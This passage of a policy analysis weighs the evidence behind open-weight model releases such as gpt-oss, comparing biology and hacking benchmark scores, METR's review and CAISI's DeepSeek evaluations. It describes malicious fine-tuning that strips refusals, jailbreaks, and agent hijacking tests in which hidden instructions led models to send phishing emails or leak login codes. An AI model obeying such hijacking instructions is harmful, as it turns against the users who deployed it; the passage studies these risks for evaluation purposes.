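If o3 is in fact High, the comparison with it does not show whether gpt-oss is above or below the High threshold. The case that gpt-oss is below it would then rest on direct evidence that the model is weak at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, well below the median expert's 42%, and 25.7% on TroubleshootingBench, where the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%.

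How much that weakness matters depends on what a novice needs. OpenAI defines High by the help a model gives to novices, but it compared the models with people who have doctorates. A model can be worse than an expert and still help a beginner a great deal. In the two novice trials described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit on digital tasks, while Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit in the laboratory. OpenAI's tests had no novice participants, so they don't show which finding is the better guide to gpt-oss.

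One external reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the assessment because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying the test provided a safety signal that nothing else did. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have beaten the expert baseline on every biology test in METR's original count.

### METR's review

METR's review is the best outside evidence on the quality of the fine-tuning, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations on bringing out dangerous capabilities or running further tests, and they had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of publishing the weights.

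The reviewers also advised OpenAI before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss, so they saw only an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of a fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the experiments in light of their advice. METR therefore reviewed the method rather than the gpt-oss results, and later checked the published paper to see what OpenAI had changed.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, although METR's table adds up to eight. Some of the adopted recommendations directly affected the results. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also added the training material METR had requested on faulty procedures, which makes the low ProtocolQA score more convincing.

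METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented. The other was to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which METR rated only partially addressed. OpenAI had not published which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, or why. The model card gives an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, the 36.4% expert score, but a reader still cannot tell how the results of the different tests combine into a verdict.

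OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR raised the issue again after the paper came out, and OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Pre-registration is meant to show outsiders that nobody changed the thresholds after seeing the scores, but outsiders cannot check this if only OpenAI can see the thresholds. As a practical compromise, METR suggested sharing concrete thresholds with the public or external reviewers before each evaluation.

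The "holistic process" creates another problem for premise 2. If o3's safeguards affected its rating, that part of the rating does not apply to gpt-oss, because an attacker can remove gpt-oss's safeguards. OpenAI may well have rated o3 on capability alone, but outsiders cannot check this without published criteria.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account. METR says this did not change its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers on the threshold criteria, the subject on which METR remained dissatisfied.

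The threat model leaves out one plausible route to a more dangerous model. A biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider such cases. MFT estimates what one attacker could do with the weights OpenAI published, but the start-up's model would give that attacker a better starting point at no cost.

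### Greenblatt's estimates

After the release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, guessed a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect count as meeting the High threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a 35% chance that o3 would. He thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job of testing with low to moderate effort, but did not accept that the results ruled out High.

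The two figures show which premise he doubted more. Suppose that gpt-oss could be High only if the stronger o3 was too. Then the chance that gpt-oss is High, given that o3 is, would be

0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 71%

On that assumption, Greenblatt thought gpt-oss would probably share whatever status o3 turned out to have. He was mostly unsure whether o3 was really below High, which further comparison of the two models could not resolve. These are one person's guesses from the published results, but they give a sense of how confident the argument could make an informed outsider.

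Greenblatt tentatively supported the release, even though he did not think OpenAI had shown the model to be safe. He estimated that it might cause around 2,000 additional deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but believed it would reduce deaths over the longer term. He also expected it to help safety research, including Redwood's own, but the expected deaths made him reluctant to endorse it strongly.

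A reader replied that gpt-oss did much worse on unusual or private benchmarks than on well-known ones, and that it posed almost no risk because it was not very capable. Greenblatt found this plausible. If the reader is right, the published scores overstate what the model can do, and the case for OpenAI's conclusion would be stronger than the one OpenAI made.

### What o3 gives an attacker in practice

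Using a helpful-only o3 as the baseline also affects how much the release appears to add. On Gryphon Free Response, the test closest to openly malicious questions, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored half a point lower than helpful-only o3. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI's released models score about 0% on this test because they always refuse. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 71.5 points higher than a closed model that refuses everything.

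| Version of the closed model | Its score | Margin of fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 72.0 | −0.5 |
| As released, refusing every question | about 0 | about +71.5 |

What an attacker can get from o3 in practice lies between these two rows, depending on how often jailbreaks and similar tricks get past OpenAI's safeguards.

The difference between the public and helpful-only versions of o3 is much smaller on the other biology tests. OpenAI reports that its closed models did not refuse harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the public o3 would probably have scored about as well as the helpful-only version on ProtocolQA. The choice of version matters for the explicitly harmful questions, which are also the ones OpenAI's safeguards are meant to address.

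An external reviewer proposed that OpenAI count a closed model's refusals as zero and then fill the gaps with answers from a model that does not refuse. The result would estimate what someone could achieve by using a closed model for most of the work and an open one for the rest. Williams and colleagues raise the same possibility when they ask whether bad actors gain from using two models together. OpenAI did not adopt the proposal, arguing that because closed models rarely refused its test questions, the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

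Wallace and colleagues said in the abstract of their August 2025 paper that their results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the 2026 conference version, they instead conclude that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The comparison with helpful-only o3 cannot support that claim on its own. Comparisons with other open models are better evidence, because people could already download those models.

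## gpt-oss compared with other open models, August 2025

OpenAI's second question was whether releasing gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI ran its biology tests on several existing open models and concluded that the release would not.

Wallace and colleagues chose three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. To see how much a web browser would help an open model, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that apparently ran on DeepSeek-R1. Their sources for this are from January and February 2025, a few months before R1-0528 came out, so the tool may have used the original R1.

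### OpenAI's four biology tests

The three rival models ran without browsing and without malicious fine-tuning (MFT), OpenAI's simulation of how an attacker could modify a model. The table's percentages are read from Wallace and colleagues' charts, so small differences may not be exact.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after MFT | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
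| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

Kimi K2 scored within about a point of fine-tuned gpt-oss on Tacit Knowledge but had the lowest score on ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues describe fine-tuned gpt-oss as slightly better than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, where it led by 4.4 points, or about five of the 108 questions. Qwen3 Thinking and R1-0528 scored higher than fine-tuned gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response, though Wallace and colleagues consider the differences on this test noise.

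Someone planning misuse could download all three rival models and use whichever suits the task, so the right baseline for each test is the best score among the three, even though no single model scored best on all four tests.

gpt-oss had its clearest lead on TroubleshootingBench, where both the released and the fine-tuned versions did better than every rival by a statistically significant margin. The benchmark's procedures are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Its questions deal with hands-on knowledge, which makes it one of the tests closest to an obstacle NTIA had named for attackers, a lack of laboratory skill.

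However, the 7.3-point lead is modest, equal to about four of the 52 questions in the test, which had one question for each procedure. Fine-tuned gpt-oss also remained well below the expert score. OpenAI could consistently report a statistically significant lead and deny a significant advance, because such a lead can be too small to help an attacker much. But it did not say how large a lead would have changed its conclusion.

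### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI and SecureBio also ran four external tests, covering virology troubleshooting, work with human pathogens, molecular biology methods and "world-class" biology, meaning knowledge that only a few experts have. Wallace and colleagues write that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than R1-0528 with browsing through the Perplexity tool. The table again gives values read from their chart.

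| Test | gpt-oss after MFT | R1-0528 without browsing | Perplexity tool | Lead of gpt-oss over the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36.4 | 40.7 | 44.8 | −8.4 |
| Human pathogens | 53.6 | 44.1 | 50.6 | +3.0 |
| Molecular biology | 48.8 | 43.0 | 44.3 | +4.5 |
| World-class biology | 47.9 | 26.7 | 43.1 | +4.8 |
| Average | 46.7 | 38.6 | 45.7 | +1.0 |

If these readings are right, the "3 to 5 points" figure applies to three of the four tests, and the average lead over all four is only about 1 point. That would make OpenAI's case a little stronger than its own summary suggests. In virology, gpt-oss scored highest with only its refusals removed, but that score, 42.2, is still below the Perplexity tool's. With browsing added, gpt-oss scored 38.2, and with the extra biology training as well, it scored 36.4, so an attacker would do better without either addition.

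SecureBio's work also included biological design tasks and manual red-teaming. OpenAI reports that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally performed above R1-0528 but below o3 in reliability and depth. It also says the browsing set-up for R1-0528 introduced some uncertainty, which was one reason OpenAI ran further comparisons itself.

### Unequal elicitation

OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals, gave it a browser and trained it further in biology. In its own tests, OpenAI did none of this for the other open models, though it used jailbreak prompts when they refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues say they did not have the capacity to fine-tune every model in the comparison, and acknowledge that they are underestimating the other models' worst-case capabilities.

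This inequality exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, so it works against the conclusion OpenAI wanted to support. If a rival scores higher despite the handicap, it probably is more capable. If gpt-oss scores higher, the extra effort might explain the difference. One way to check is to compare all the models without browsing or biology training:

| Test | Lead of fine-tuned gpt-oss over the best rival | Lead without browsing or biology training |
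|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | +1.1 | −6.6 |
| Gryphon Free Response | −5.3 | −14.3 |
| ProtocolQA | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +7.3 | +4.6 |

The last column shows scores for the released gpt-oss, except on Gryphon Free Response. The released model refused every question there, so the column shows the 62.5 scored by the version with its refusals removed.

This correction makes gpt-oss look weaker relative to its rivals on all four tests, which favours OpenAI's conclusion. But gpt-oss still leads on TroubleshootingBench, so unequal elicitation cannot fully explain that lead.

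An attacker would use a browser and extra training with any model, so the ideal comparison would give both to every model. In SecureBio's tests, browsing raised gpt-oss's average by 2.4 points, from 45.2 to 47.6, while the Perplexity tool scored 7.1 points higher than R1-0528 without browsing. Perplexity may have done more than add a browser, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the rivals had at least as much to gain as gpt-oss.

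There are also reasons to expect the opposite. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use a browser before the experiment, and it knew how to train the model further. METR had found that the original R1 lacked native support for tools. The rival models are also much larger and therefore harder to fine-tune. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and R1 has 671 billion, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b.

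Correcting for elicitation makes the release of gpt-oss look safer because it makes the open models already in circulation look more dangerous. Browsing raised gpt-oss's score on Tacit Knowledge by 8.4 points. If Kimi K2 gained as much, it would score 83.0, above both o3 (76.9) and the experts' consensus answers (80). This is only an extrapolation, but it shows how under-elicited scores for rival models could mislead someone interested in absolute risk, since an open model could already have been closer to High capability than anyone had measured.

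### Two versions of OpenAI's claim

In the research paper, Wallace and colleagues claim that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. In the introduction to the model card, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that on most tests an existing open model without any fine-tuning nearly matched gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning.

The figures clearly support the paper's claim. At least one rival scored higher than the released gpt-oss on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response, and gpt-oss was only 2.7 points ahead on ProtocolQA. The Gryphon result is partly due to the test setup, because the released gpt-oss scored zero for refusing while OpenAI jailbroke the rivals. But even with its refusals removed, gpt-oss without browsing scored below all three rivals.

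The model card's claim that other open models came near fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the four tests depends on what counts as "near". They came close on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response, but not on TroubleshootingBench, so the claim holds only if the 4.4-point gap on ProtocolQA also counts as near. Wallace and colleagues call the fine-tuned model "in general" the most capable of the open models.

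The better-supported claim is less useful for judging misuse because it concerns a version that attackers could easily change. The model card covers the right version of gpt-oss but doesn't compare it with the right versions of other models. METR focused its review on the High threshold, not this comparison.

### When the baseline is fixed

OpenAI started with R1-0528 as its main open comparator. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the assessment, too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI added them to its own tests. OpenAI then cited both as having caught up with fine-tuned gpt-oss. Their arrival changed gpt-oss's margins without any change to gpt-oss:

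| Test | Lead of fine-tuned gpt-oss over R1-0528 | Lead over the best of all three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | +7.0 | +1.1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | −2.9 | −5.3 |
| ProtocolQA | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +7.3 | +7.3 |
| Average | +4.0 | +1.9 |

The average lead fell by about half, entirely because of results on the first two tests, whose questions span the stages of creating a biological threat. On the two tests of laboratory procedures, the newer models scored below R1-0528 and so did not change the baseline. The claim that they had caught up is therefore only partly true.

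The model card's claim would have been hard to make with R1-0528 alone, because R1-0528 came close to fine-tuned gpt-oss on at most two of the four tests (Gryphon Free Response and, arguably, ProtocolQA). Kimi K2's score on Tacit Knowledge provided the third. The paper's claim about the released gpt-oss does not depend on the comparison date in this way, because R1-0528 had already matched that model on Tacit Knowledge.

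The latest baseline is the correct one for measuring what a release adds. By 5 August, people could download Kimi K2 whether or not OpenAI had planned for it. However, the developer also chooses the release date, so a developer that finds an uncomfortably large margin can wait for a rival to close it and then justify publishing the same model. The order of releases also matters, as it did under Meta's "uniquely enable" test.

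gpt-oss itself became part of the baseline for later releases. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They also count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Later assessors should therefore include modified copies in the baseline, not just the models as their developers published them.

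### A step that can repeat

OpenAI's two questions can be written as a rule for release. Let s be the model's capability after malicious fine-tuning, H the High threshold, b(t) the capability of the best open model available on date t, and d the largest advance the developer will accept. Treating capability as a single number for simplicity, the developer may release the model if

s < H and s − b(t) < d

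b(t) rises as developers publish better models, so the second condition becomes easier to meet over time. Only the first puts a limit on the total.

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this combination of an absolute and a relative threshold seemed like the right rule, "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing". OpenAI did not commit to withholding gpt-oss in that case.

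Mowshowitz was less convinced that gpt-oss had passed the relative test. He thought one of OpenAI's charts showed "a potentially substantial jump", but he saw smaller jumps on other tests. He also noted that gpt-oss is cheaper and easier to run than Kimi K2, which test scores do not measure, but he was unsure whether this would matter to people with bad intentions. In his view, OpenAI had released a smaller, cheaper and more effective model because it was not effective enough to count as a big advance, and this could happen again.

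On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss raised the best open-model score from 18.4% to 25.7%. Two more increases of the same size would bring it to 33.0% and then 40.3%, above the 36.4% expert score that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. The developer behind each increase could truthfully report an advance no larger than the one OpenAI accepted.

Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of small increases could otherwise bring open models to High or Critical capability. They also expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. In that case, they think safe releases will probably need both new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for particular tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

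The absolute threshold would stop the series if developers applied it strictly, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI does because it has not published its criteria. Other developers may have a different threshold or none. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target", tied to the company's internal framework and without external oversight. METR and other outside experts did review the method, but they had no say over the release. Transformer also reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

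### Does one release affect the next?

Mowshowitz granted that if Meta, DeepSeek and others were going to publish whatever they liked, a small advance by OpenAI would make little difference. A rule of "no better at all" would make sense only as a norm that several developers followed. Comparing gpt-oss with existing models captures most of the direct effect on misuse if the release doesn't change what other developers do, but otherwise it leaves out the release's effect on later models.

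Mowshowitz pointed out that gpt-oss shows its full chain of thought, which other developers can use to train their own models (distillation) or to try to work out OpenAI's methods. He expected Chinese companies to do so. He considered this the main practical downside of the release, which he called a huge mistake even leaving direct misuse aside. The models that DeepSeek and Alibaba published in the following weeks do not show that he was right, because both companies had competitive models before gpt-oss came out.

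Greenblatt, whose risk estimates appear above, thought the tests strongly supported OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at helping with biological misuse. But he considered the overall risk from models this capable more relevant to avoiding a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its standards because others have. His figure of around 2,000 expected deaths also depended on the baseline, and he said it would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer or if the others were always at least as careful as OpenAI.

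That dependence is a weakness of the relative test, because the less careful other developers are, the more dangerous a model OpenAI can publish while still reporting a small margin. NTIA's caution about distributing an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist applies here. The policy researcher David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful than what other providers already offered unmonitored, and added that those models "can already enable bioterrorism". If he is right, the margin is small because the baseline is already unacceptably dangerous.

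Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, read the evidence much more optimistically. In Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, published on the day of the release, he called the fears OpenAI's leaders expressed about open models in 2023 "overblown". He thought the marginal risks had proved less extreme than many people expected, at least for text-only models, and that Meta and Chinese developers had shown OpenAI "there was no risk here".

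Experience with earlier releases is evidence against predictions that models of that level would quickly cause obvious disasters. But a rare catastrophe could be unlikely in any given year and still be a serious risk, so a few years without one are weak evidence about that risk, and even weaker evidence about more capable models. Lambert also described OpenAI's forthcoming research paper as presenting ways to stop people from fine-tuning away a model's safety, whereas Wallace and colleagues showed that an attacker could fine-tune it away.

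The benchmark scores may also be misleading. In the discussion of Greenblatt's estimates, the reader who doubted gpt-oss's results wrote that it ranked below the largest Qwen models on private tests, and sometimes below Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters. If the same is true in biology, gpt-oss may not have advanced open models at all. Developers may have tuned rival open models to well-known benchmarks too, according to another comment. Inflated scores on both sides would partly cancel out when the models are compared, but they would still overstate what each model can do.

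### Open releases after gpt-oss

Developers have not settled on OpenAI's method or any other. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that there are no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly, and that safety practices vary widely across developers and jurisdictions. It recommends basing a model's degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment.

Meta relied more heavily on the relative test for Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming. It found that the model's capabilities were weaker than those of other open models and inferred that the release was safe. It did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. The omission matters less in a relative comparison if the other models are also tested without fine-tuning, but one expert could still modify the model and share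 the result.

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. The model has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics processor. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta evaluated it against the company's own safety framework. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Readers cannot tell from a rating like this how much the model adds to what they could already download. They would need scores for named comparators, such as the results for a "reference class" of similar models that Meta promises, in its framework, to include in its published reports.

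On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would soon publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. This would be a harder case than Muse Glimmer. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the original Muse Spark probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta offered the model as a service after adding several layers of mitigations.

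That rating does not automatically apply to version 1.2. But if the newer model has similar capabilities, people with the weights could remove or bypass the safeguards that made the service acceptable. The release could then add considerable risk compared with keeping the model closed, though the added risk might be small compared with the best open models of August 2026.

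## The US government's comparisons for DeepSeek, from September 2025

OpenAI had used DeepSeek's R1-0528 as a baseline for gpt-oss. Eight weeks after gpt-oss came out, the US government compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones, including gpt-oss.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the tests. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like NTIA, belongs to the Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI also had to assess international competition in AI and the security risks of using what the government called adversaries' AI systems.

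NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, summarises CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The tests used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs. CAISI can have done this only for the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of the other three. The DeepSeek results therefore describe the downloadable models, without the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service.

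### The comparator behind each headline

| Headline claim | DeepSeek model | American comparator |
|---|---|---|
| The best US model solves over 20% more software and cyber tasks | V3.1 | GPT-5 or Opus 4, depending on the benchmark |
| A US model costs 35% less at a similar level of performance | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini |
| DeepSeek agents are 12 times more likely to obey a hijacker | R1-0528 | Average of US "frontier" models |
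| DeepSeek answers 94% of malicious requests after a jailbreak, US models 8% | R1-0528 | Average of US reference models |

CAISI was fair to DeepSeek in using its best model for each subject, V3.1 for capability and R1-0528 for security. The American comparator also changes: it is sometimes the strongest models, sometimes a small, cheap one, and sometimes an average. NIST does not say in its summary whether either average included gpt-oss, which matters because gpt-oss was the only American model in the evaluation with downloadable weights.

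### Capability

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, lists many of the scores side by side. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. CVE-Bench and Cybench test hacking, SWE-Bench Verified tests software engineering, the next three test knowledge, and the last two are mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
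|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 93.1 |
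| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 84.3 |

The "over 20%" in the headline is a relative figure. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of 11.9 percentage points, or 22% in relative terms. On the hacking tests, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1. The security news site iHLS quotes the upper end, "up to 80%", so headlines about the same report gave very different numbers.

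GPT-5's lead in hacking is too large to be explained by the test set-up. In a separate check of Cybench runs, NIST found three instances in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so these could account for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

The overall result changes when gpt-oss is the comparator. DeepSeek V3.1 scores higher than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, including by 12.2 points in software engineering, and lower only on the two hacking tests.

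### Hijacking, jailbreaking and cost

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read and send email. In a hijacking attack, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. CAISI's simulated agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong reports that R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model did so in none.

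The victim of a hijacking is the person or company that deployed the agent. These results are a strong reason to be careful about building an email assistant on DeepSeek. They provide very little evidence about misuse, because someone who wants DeepSeek to write phishing emails can ask it directly.

The jailbreaking result is more relevant to misuse, but like the earlier refusal tests of R1, it measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests, not how useful its answers are.

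NIST headed its cost finding "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the 35% figure comes from a comparison with one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini. CAISI matched it with V3.1 by performance, not size. That is a reasonable way to compare costs, since a low price doesn't help users if the model can't do the task.

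CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, objected that the comparison relied on API prices, although people can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, and that it left out newer DeepSeek models whose prices were more than 50% lower at the same level of performance. The second objection is stronger, since running such large models privately requires expensive hardware. If a set of tasks cost $100 with V3.1 and $65 with GPT-5-mini, halving DeepSeek's price would bring its cost down to $50, about 23% less than GPT-5-mini's, assuming the newer model used the same amount of text as V3.1.

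### A comparison of products

CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, as instructed. NIST said that application developers, consumers and national security were exposed to the models' shortcomings. For a developer choosing between DeepSeek's service and OpenAI's, GPT-5 is an obvious baseline. Axios reports that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. American products are also the right comparison for judging that ban, because officials would probably use them instead.

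The evaluation can't show what the release of R1 in January 2025 added to misuse, because all four American models in the comparison came out later. CAISI would have needed to compare R1 with models that people could already download at the time, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

V3.1 came out about two weeks after gpt-oss, so CAISI's scores give a rough estimate of its margin over an existing open model. V3.1 scored 5.5 points lower than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench and 9.5 points lower on Cybench. On these tests, V3.1 gave no extra hacking ability to people who could already run gpt-oss. NIST does not draw this conclusion in its summary, and the conclusion would need checking with versions of both models that attackers had fine-tuned.

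### gpt-oss and R1-0528 as each other's reference

OpenAI and CAISI had different reasons for comparing gpt-oss with R1-0528, so the comparisons aren't circular, though they may seem so. OpenAI used R1-0528 as a baseline because it wanted to know what gpt-oss would add to the open models already in circulation, including R1-0528. CAISI then used gpt-oss as one of its American references for R1-0528, to see how DeepSeek compared with the alternatives from the US.

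The order of release matters only for OpenAI's question about what a release adds. R1-0528 came out in May 2025, so it was already available when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August. Because gpt-oss came later, it cannot serve as a baseline for what R1-0528 added. A company choosing between the two in September could ignore the dates, because both were available.

The results are also compatible, since a model can be ahead in some skills and behind in others. OpenAI tested biology and found that its fine-tuned gpt-oss was better than R1-0528 at laboratory procedures but slightly worse on long answers about biological threats. CAISI found gpt-oss better at hacking and R1-0528 better on the other six benchmarks, including a 10.1-point lead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

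CAISI's figures also allow a comparison of gpt-oss's hacking ability with that of other open models, which OpenAI did not provide. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss beat R1-0528 by 6.2 points on CVE-Bench and 14.0 on Cybench, which suggests that its release advanced open models in cybersecurity. The advance over the best open model may have been smaller, because CAISI's table omits Qwen3 and the original Kimi K2, and a benchmark of 40 tasks gives imprecise scores.

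Neither comparison shows that either model was safe to publish. Even if both models could help a novice cause serious harm, OpenAI would still have found a small margin and CAISI would still have found DeepSeek behind GPT-5. Neither evaluation tested whether people achieved more with one model than with the other.

### The Commerce Secretary's reading, and a critic's

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This fairly describes V3.1's hacking scores next to GPT-5's, but it poorly describes the MMLU-Pro results, where GPT-5 led by 0.8 points, and is wrong for most of the comparisons with gpt-oss.

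The claim that DeepSeek lagged in adoption also depends on the comparator. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. That was about 25% more than gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the evaluation, received in its first month. But NIST's December figures imply that people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1 in the month after release.

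Lutnick also said that the weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results support a warning about DeepSeek's models but not about foreign AI in general, because CAISI's evaluation included no other foreign developer's models. In 2026, CAISI tested a different Chinese model, which did much better on hijacking.

Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" models that comply with almost any request, called the report a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he asked why CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, and argued that including them would have shown that weak safeguards are common among open models. He also wanted older American models tested and objected to private benchmarks that outsiders cannot reproduce.

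Hartford is wrong that CAISI included no other open model, since gpt-oss was one of the four models it compared DeepSeek with. His main point still has some support, because Cisco had found Llama 3.1 almost as easy to jailbreak as R1, so including Llama would probably have made DeepSeek look less unusual. But in DeepSeek's own tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was much more resistant than R1, so openness alone doesn't explain R1's result. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers can't choose GPT-5 or Opus 4, so it would have learned more from a wider set of open models.

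CAISI's later publications partly address the issue of private benchmarks, although they do not mention Hartford. A developer can inflate a model's score by training it on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. Private questions avoid this but make the results harder to check. CAISI says it also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results for a later DeepSeek model.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025

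Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, on 6 November 2025. CAISI reported two comparisons this time. The model was better than earlier open models, but still worse at hacking and software engineering than leading American models, even GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were by then some months old.

The comparison with other open models is the relevant one for judging what the release of Kimi K2 Thinking added. The model beat every other open model in CAISI's table on seven of the eight benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, it scored 8.3 points higher than gpt-oss, the previous best. The exception was Cybench, where gpt-oss remained 9.5 points ahead. The release may therefore have helped attackers with some hacking tasks but not with others.

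CAISI emphasised that the model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. V3.1 is a good baseline for measuring Chinese developers' progress, but it is too low for assessing misuse of hacking skills, because attackers could already download gpt-oss.

### How CAISI computes a lag in months

The main result of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, is that the open-weight model is about eight months behind the frontier. To calculate this lag, CAISI first combined many benchmark scores into a single capability score for each model.

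CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The models play the part of students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

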